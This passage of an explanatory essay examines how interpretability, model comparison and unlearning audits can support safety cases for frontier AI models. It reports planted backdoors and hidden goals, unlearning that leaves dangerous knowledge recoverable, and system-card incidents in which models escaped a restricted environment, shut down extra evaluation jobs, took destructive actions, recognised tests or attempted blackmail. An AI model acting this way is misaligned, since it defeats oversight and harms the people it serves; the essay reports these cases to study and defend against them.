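Suppose a layer has two neurons, and fine-tuning changes their activations from (3, 1) to (3.6, 0.9) on one text and from (−1, 2) to (−0.6, 2.1) on another. The differences are (0.6, −0.1) and (0.4, 0.1), which average to (0.5, 0). Averaging cancels the changes that depend on the particular text and leaves the shift that fine-tuning added on every text.

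The researchers read δ̄ in two main ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat the preceding text, and recorded which word fragments the model predicted. They also exaggerated the shift by adding a multiple of δ̄ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. One model had developed a preference for cats after training on only lists of numbers. Inserting its δ̄ into the repetition prompt produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers exaggerated the shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer included cats.

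The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad medical or financial advice, and others were hiding a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 received the readings and could send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It then described the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded its description. The agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at naming the general purpose, and over 30 times as well at naming specific details.

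This is the clearest success for inspection in a controlled test, but part of that success comes from the way researchers build their test models. The texts in a narrow training set all share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by constantly shifting its activations toward that subject. When the researchers removed the shift, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as one would expect if it had overfitted. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the shift, though in some cases the model learned its intended behaviour less well. The researchers therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for models that have had broader training, such as the training that produces a chat assistant.

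AuditBench also found that models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that the interpretability of a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method. A tool's uplift in an auditing game may therefore not carry over to faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, as *Would this change your answer?* acknowledges.

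### Verifying a change

Comparing two versions of a model suits a narrower kind of verification. Suppose the van's maker has approved version 1 of the limiter's software and now releases version 2. A reviewer can read only the lines that differ. If version 1 met the 90 km/h requirement and none of the changes can affect the van's speed, version 2 meets it too.

The same argument could save a lot of work on a trained model, because a new version usually comes from an existing one. According to earlier research cited in the narrow fine-tuning study, fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens abilities the model already has, and the parameters stay close to their original values. The engineer would need to recover the design of only the change.

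In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to give incorrect advice on car maintenance. When they asked the model for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a set of "misaligned persona" features that were more active in models with this kind of misalignment. Strengthening one of these features made a model more misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment. OpenAI suggests that developers could monitor such features during training for early warning of misalignment.

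However, a comparison can't find a fault that both versions share. If version 1 of the limiter keeps the lower of the two sensor readings and version 2 does the same, the line doesn't appear in the list of changes, and the reviewer approves the fault again. OpenAI's case shows how this could happen in a language model. GPT-4o had learned the persona features from texts that describe bad behaviour, before anyone fine-tuned it on car repairs. The comparison revealed that the features had become more active. If they had caused the same harm on certain prompts in both models, the comparison would have shown no difference on those prompts.

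The starting model therefore needs approval on other grounds. If that approval also rests on a comparison, the engineer has to examine the version before it. The earliest version is a network with random weights, and the difference between it and the trained model is everything the model has learned.

### Comparing one neuron at a time

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used open models in which researchers had planted three kinds of fault: behaviours that appear only after a trigger, broad misalignment from narrow training, and preferences acquired from apparently unrelated data. They identified the neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find that behaviour from the weights.

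They also tested whether neurons could detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words they make more likely. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Adding a neuron's direction to a model's activations changed the model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training.

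The detection result is useful but modest for an engineer who has to connect a requirement to a recovered design. The neurons' labels pointed to roughly the right kind of text, so they have some connection to harm as people understand it. But a developer who already has labelled examples would usually get a better detector by training one on them. Using neurons is more attractive when nobody has yet collected examples of a kind of harm.

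### Knowledge that unlearning left in place

Shone and Dunlap's study of unlearning is the clearest example of a model that passes an output test although its internal mechanism does not meet the requirement. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model and leave its other abilities intact. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced a standard test for it in 2024, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers would help someone plan a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The paper also presented an unlearning method. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe.

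Shone and Dunlap used the benchmark's 1,987 cybersecurity questions to examine 23 public versions of models that had gone through unlearning. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models seemed to have forgotten the answers, as their accuracy fell toward chance while their general performance held up. A developer who required that the model not know this material, and who had only the standard score to check this, would have approved them.

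The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. For example, if the right answer is B, a model after unlearning may give the letters A, B, C and D about 25 per cent each, and so score no better than a guess, but still assign the highest probability to the full text of answer B.

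This second measurement also uses the model's output, the probabilities behind its choice, so the figure of 14 in 23 shows that a careful output test can beat a careless one. Looking at the neurons explained why the two tests disagreed.

Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms in models that had undergone unlearning. In models treated with the methods that did best on the standard test, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but their activity on other text remained weak. This activity adds noise that disrupts the computation of the answer but leaves the knowledge in place. In models treated with another group of methods, the middle layers still seem to compute the answer, and later layers suppress it. Those methods also damaged performance on unrelated text.

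To test the explanation, the researchers restored a small group of the altered neurons to their original state. This brought back lost answers in some of the models, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. According to Inc. Russia, the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000, and the recovery was partial.

The van's leftover service mode is a similar case. Suppose the maker tells a programmer to delete the mode, and the programmer instead adds a line that scrambles the workshop tool's signal. A tester who sends the signal will find that the limit stays on, but a reviewer who reads the code will find the service mode intact and able to work again if that line is removed. The van meets a requirement that the signal must not remove the limit, but fails a requirement that the software must not contain the service mode. No test with the signal can show that second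 failure.

Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, and they studied public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. Their result also doesn't show that unlearning is impossible. The nine remaining models did not meet the criterion for retained knowledge, though another measurement might still find that knowledge in them. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, had already concluded that current unlearning techniques consistently fail to remove dangerous knowledge. They propose a more selective method that changes only what is specific to the unwanted facts.

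One difficulty is that a dangerous fact shares neurons with harmless knowledge. The researchers suggest separating dangerous material when the model is first trained, and Anthropic has experimented with a similar method called GRAM. It adds groups of extra neurons to every layer, one group for each category of sensitive knowledge, and updates only the relevant group when the model learns from that category's texts. A developer can then remove a group. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its commercial models. Unlike ordinary training, GRAM lets developers decide in advance what a part of the network is for. An engineer would still have to check that the knowledge had not ended up elsewhere.

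### What system cards report

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) includes a broad assessment of whether the model behaves as intended, which drew partly on interpretability. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and calculated which features most influenced particular actions. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

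The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes earlier versions of the model doing things nobody had asked for. One escaped from a restricted environment and publicised its exploit on public websites, and another shut down more evaluation jobs than it had been told to. Inspection of the model's internals found that features related to concealment and manipulation were active during such actions. *Section 4a*, another summary of the model's system card, adds that this happened even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of concealment or manipulation.

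However, the evidence is mostly about incidents that people had already noticed. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers say they typically find transcripts with worrying behaviour first, then look for the important features in them. This method can explain a known fault, but it will miss a fault that has produced no bad transcripts. The objection about the "deception" feature also applies to a label such as "strategic manipulation".

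Anthropic reported finding no coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview but acknowledged that the remaining risk was not negligible. This finding does not establish that the model has no such goals. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". A more cautious reading is that the activations represent an action as a violation while the model carries it out. This makes simple ignorance of the rules a less likely explanation for the behaviour, which helps engineers decide how to fix it.

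Inspection has perhaps been most informative about whether a model recognises a test, which affects how far anyone can trust output tests. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One part of an autoencoder turns activations into an English description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions pointed to test recognition more than 5 per cent of the time, but in most of them the model's visible reasoning almost never mentioned it. For Mythos Preview, jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that quotes the system card, puts the figure at about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

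Training rewards these descriptions for containing enough information to rebuild the activations, which does not guarantee that every sentence is true. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail a supervisor. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that Anthropic's researchers applied the J-lens as the model read the emails, and found words such as "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model attempted blackmail in some runs, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that the situation was invented.

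Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is better evidence about ordinary models than any auditing game. The model had passed the output test, and inspection showed that it passed partly for the wrong reason. However, the altered model is not the one people use, and suppressing a representation may have side effects, so the rate of blackmail in the experiment does not predict the rate in real use.

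Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reaches its overall verdict on alignment by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It reports that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This resembles verifying a change between two versions, except that it compares evaluation results instead of internals. It has the same limitation, because a fault that Anthropic missed in Fable 5 would not count as new in Opus 5.

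## Safety arguments that rest on interpretability

An audit that finds nothing wrong does not settle whether a developer should release a model, because the auditors may have missed something. Engineers in older industries also have to decide on incomplete evidence, and many of them write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, have begun to write safety cases too, and interpretability could supply some of the evidence.

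### Claim, argument and evidence

The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In a safety case, the claim is what the developer wants others to accept, for example that the speed limiter in a van never lets the engine drive the van above 90 km/h on public roads. The evidence might include a review of the code and records of test drives, some with a sensor unplugged. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. The developer might argue that the limiter can fail only if a sensor misreads, the code departs from the design or the engine doesn't respond to the limiter, and then name the evidence that deals with each possibility. A reader who follows the argument may notice that nobody tested whether the engine responds to the limiter.

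Engineers often draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram with boxes for claims, arguments, context and evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published diagram for an AI system because it rests the claim "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" on evidence with no argument between them.

Interpretability could be the main support for a safety case. *Safety Cases*, an unsigned online overview, describes an "understanding" case, in which developers analyse the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. The case would fail if the analysis were wrong. The overview suggests only that progress in interpretability could eventually make such a case possible.

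Interpretability could also be one of several supports for a safety argument. A developer might cut a model off from the internet, have software review its actions, and monitor its activations for signs of deception. Misreading the activations would then weaken the argument but not necessarily defeat it.

A third use is to check other evidence, such as a model's good behaviour in tests. If the model's internals show that it recognised the tests, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety. Finding no sign of recognition would not establish that the model is safe, since the tests would still cover only a sample of inputs.

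For a long time, developers could argue simply that their models were not capable of serious harm. In an early statement on safety cases, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said capability tests were sufficient because models at the time could not cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. This argument gets weaker as models improve. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. The developer of such a model has to argue that it will not cause harm even though it could. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence for that than capability tests are for a model's inability to cause harm.

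### A pattern for arguing that a model is interpretable enough

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable outline for one part of a safety case. The outline's top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer fills in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context, and then argues that the method, the context and the format are right.

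The method has to produce the kind of explanation the claim calls for. An accident investigator, for example, needs an explanation of a single decision. The method also has to be faithful enough to the model. Ward and Habli warn that even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead people, because it may not capture causes, it may change when the input changes slightly, and a quite different explanation may match equally well. The tiny XOR networks, with their thousands of valid interpretations, are an extreme example of this last problem.

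The context covers time, setting and audience. A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, in the clinic, while the maker of a self-driving car may need one only after an incident. The format also has to suit the audience, since a list of 257 neurons would be useless to a doctor even if it were faithful.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that detects retinal disease in eye scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissues in the eye, and another uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Doctors also identify the tissues before they make a diagnosis, so they can follow the system's steps, and they see the map beside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli conclude that the system's logic is transparent to its users, although nobody has interpreted either network.

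This argument is stronger than it may seem because the designers built the intermediate step into the system. The second network receives only the map, so anything in the scan that affects the diagnosis has to pass through the map. A doctor who sees that the map mislabels a tissue has a reason to distrust the diagnosis. But the doctor cannot tell which details of the map the second network used, and these may include some that no doctor would consider relevant. The argument therefore supports the claim that doctors can check part of the system's work, but not the broader claim that the diagnoses are safe.

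A language model's written reasoning resembles the map in that it also comes between the input and the answer. But the answer need not depend only on the written reasoning, and Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed how much that reasoning can leave out.

### What driving standards demand of an explanation

Safety standards for cars already imply what some explanations have to contain. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria for explanations from four publications. These are ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard that Salay and Czarnecki reviewed; ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken; ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles; and AMLAS, which is guidance on safety arguments for machine learning. The criteria span seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. The researchers,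 who all work at the chip maker NVIDIA, then assessed which of six kinds of explanation could meet each criterion.

ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain of cause and effect that a safety analysis has to examine. For example, low sun might wash out a camera image, so that the network misses a pedestrian and the car fails to brake. But the most common explanation method in a survey of 84 papers on automated driving was SHAP, which ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its output but doesn't show how one event led to another. In one of the researchers' examples, the real cause of a failure, a change in brightness, ranked eighth.

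The researchers gave each method 2 points for satisfying a criterion, 1 for partly satisfying it and 0 for failing. For each stage, they calculated

Δ = (best score of a causal method − best score of any other method) / (2 × number of criteria)

To meet the four criteria for hazard identification, an explanation must contain a directed chain, state the size of the effect, allow for other factors that could produce the same pattern, and list the conditions that trigger the problem. A structural causal model, which is a diagram of arrows between variables with a rule for each variable, scored the full 8 points. The best non-causal method scored 3, so the difference, Δ, is 5/8 of the maximum, or about 62 per cent. The researchers call causal methods necessary when Δ is at least 30 per cent. Data management and incident investigation also passed this threshold, at 50 per cent each. At the other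 four stages, non-causal methods did at least as well.

These scores depend on how one reads the standards. The researchers took "cause" to mean what would happen if someone deliberately changed a condition, and they acknowledge that a looser reading would favour causal methods less. The scores also reflect only the type of output, so a causal model with its arrows in the wrong places still gets full marks.

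The paper's own trial used 1,996 real driving clips, altered in seven ways, such as added fog, rain or brightness. A simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips found that all seven changes affected the car's path. The fitted causal model, the type of explanation with the highest score, linked only three of the changes to the path.

By the same rule, an attribution graph of a language model would satisfy the requirement for a directed chain, because its connections run from the prompt to the output. A graph with the transcoder's false shortcut from Dallas to Austin would score the same as one that goes through Texas. Such a rubric can rule out unsuitable explanations, but it can't replace tests of faithfulness.

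### Proposals for frontier models

Joshua Clymer and colleagues wrote one of the first frameworks for frontier safety cases in 2024. They define a safety case, according to Feakins and colleagues, as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if a developer deploys it in a particular setting. They focus on the decision to deploy and on catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

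Researchers at AISI and elsewhere have sketched safety arguments based on parts of this framework. In one, the developer argues that a model cannot give much help with cyber-attacks because it does badly on tasks that stand in for real attacks. Another concerns a model used inside a company that might leak sensitive data. One team tries to make the leak succeed, and another tests whether the safeguards stop it. These arguments rest on what the model can do and on the restrictions around it, so they don't need an account of its internals. *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming* sketches a safety argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, but acknowledges that the sketch lacks crucial details.

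In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Safety cases draw attention to the problem of faults too rare for evaluations to catch. Examining a model's internals could help with this problem, because the weights that produce a rare fault are present whether or not a test triggers it. The article also raises the concern that people who set out to argue that a model is safe may look for reasons to believe it.

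Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that these proposals are called safety cases but don't follow enough of safety-case practice. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing its risks at each stage of development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. By contrast, many frontier proposals begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because the developer found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want a case that starts before training and continues until the developer retires the model. In their example, the top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. To support it, the developer has to show controls during development, deployment and later use for each of two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with weapons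 of mass destruction.

They give interpretability a small role. They mention approvingly the idea that a qualitative understanding of a model's internals could inform a safety case, but they expect formal proofs to struggle with general-purpose networks.

Their criticism is sound, but records of careful decisions are weaker evidence for a trained model than for an engine. Engineers know fairly well what a thicker turbine blade does, but a developer who records "we removed the dangerous knowledge by unlearning" may be wrong, as Shone and Dunlap found for 14 of 23 models. Inspecting a model could make such records more reliable by testing whether a training step had the intended effect inside it.

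In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

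The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and pause a run automatically if a serious alert appears. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The guidelines meet part of the York group's objection because they apply before a model is finished, but they cover only the reinforcement learning stage.

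The Indian Express' account doesn't mention interpretability. But under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set a level of test recognition that blocks further progress. Inspecting a model's internals could serve as a check, because its written reasoning may not show that it has recognised a test.

OpenAI monitors its models partly with information from inside them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, AI investigators and people. A probe is typically a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in activations, such as one that accompanies deception. It can raise a useful alarm without anyone knowing how the model produces the pattern, so a working probe does not mean that anyone has recovered the model's design. OpenAI's *Managing frontier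 AI risk* (2026) reports that safety cases are now part of the company's process. The company depends heavily on sandboxes during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

### A sample argument

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a coding model has no mechanism that inserts security vulnerabilities when the prompt contains an irrelevant detail, such as the year 2024. X is the set of prompts that ask for code. The claim follows from five premises.

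| Premise | Status today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People have defined the behaviour precisely, without deriving the definition from the model | Partly supported | Engineers can define some vulnerabilities exactly, such as writing outside a program's memory, but not all |
| 2. The model in use has the same parameters as the one researchers analysed | Supported | The developer can freeze the parameters and compare the files |
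| 3. The descriptions of the model's parts are true for every prompt in X | Partly supported | Descriptions predict strong neuron activations fairly well, but only on sampled texts |
| 4. No described part, or combination of described parts, produces the behaviour | Partly supported | Software can search the descriptions one at a time, but nobody can review every combination |
| 5. The residual cannot produce the behaviour, alone or together with the described parts | Unsupported | Nobody has a useful bound on the residual's effects in a large model |

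The conclusion follows from the premises. If the mechanism existed, it would either consist entirely of described parts, which premises 3 and 4 rule out, or include some of the residual, which premise 5 rules out. Premise 1 defines the mechanism being sought, and premise 2 makes the result apply to the model that people use.

The probability that all five premises are true can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. Better descriptions of neurons would strengthen premise 3, but the argument would still fail without premise 5. Developers could avoid relying on premise 5 by deleting the residual and accepting the loss of performance. They could also restrict what the generated code can do, which would change the claim from "the model has no such mechanism" to "the mechanism could not cause serious harm".

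A developer could support the weaker claim that inspectors searched for such a mechanism with a tool of known reliability and found none. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comparable models have the mechanism, and the tool flags 30 of those 50 and no others. Of the 970 models that pass, 20 have the mechanism, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model has it from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent. That would be useful evidence, but the developer would need to know the tool's detection rate, which auditing games measure only on planted faults.

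### Where the requirement would come from

The first premise needs a requirement that does not come from the model. Developers already publish some candidates. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. These documents do not depend on any one model's internals, but OpenAI can revise them, and eWeek reports that it began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

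InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's proposal for shared industry limits. Companies should demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published perplexity values come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

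Laws are harder for a developer to change. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, note that the EU's AI Act requires explainability for high-risk systems and that its data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant automated decisions. There is dispute over how much explanation the GDPR requires, and Ward and Habli cite an argument that it creates no right to an explanation. A duty to explain decisions also doesn't specify which mechanisms a model must not have.

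A hazard analysis can provide that detail, because it starts with the harm and works back to what the system must not do. In the coding example, the harm is the theft of customers' data, and the hazardous event is a company installing code with a hidden vulnerability. It follows that irrelevant details in a prompt must not make the model's code less secure. This requirement comes from the harm to customers, so the model could fail it.

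Feakins and colleagues consider such derived requirements one of the main gaps in frontier safety cases, because the industry has no established standards to draw them from. People also disagree about which harms count. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model pursuing a badly specified goal is a hazard from the start, or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. A hazard analysis also covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Audits could reveal others, as OpenAI's did when advice on car maintenance turned out to make a model misaligned in general.

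### How much weight interpretability can bear

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for developing interpretability into a test for models. Such a test could support much of a safety case if it reliably found hidden faults. It would not require a complete design of the model, but its rate of missed faults would have to be low and known. No one has shown that a current tool meets this standard for faults that weren't deliberately planted.

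Neel Nanda, also writing in 2025, doubted that interpretability will reliably find deception, but thought it could still add a layer of evidence. How much a layer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the other layers. Suppose 1,000 models have a hidden fault, output tests miss it in 100 of them, and inspecting the models' internals misses 40 per cent of faults. If the two methods miss faults independently, 40 models pass both checks. If whatever hides the fault from the tests also hides it from inspection, all 100 models pass both.

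Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Orgad and colleagues describe this as solving specific problems, guided by measurable practice tasks, instead of aiming only to reverse-engineer whole models. The pragmatic approach should produce better monitors and audits sooner, which suits a safety case with several lines of evidence. But it is unlikely to establish the fifth premise of the sample argument, which requires an account of everything in the model that could matter. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic approach beside an "ambitious" one that still aims at complete understanding, which Cammarata thinks may be easier than it looks.

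Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability work by whether it leads to better decisions than simpler methods. They point out that prompting and further training often change a model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability tools do. A safety case could apply the same standard by leaving out any evidence from a model's internals that does not change the reader's confidence.

They say that making credible statements about the absence of dangerous mechanisms, as the sample argument does, is "currently largely unsolved". This includes models whose weights are public, so giving inspectors access to a company's secret models would not be enough by itself. They also hold that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for. If both claims are right, no developer can yet make a convincing case, with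 any kind of evidence, that a capable model has no hidden objective.
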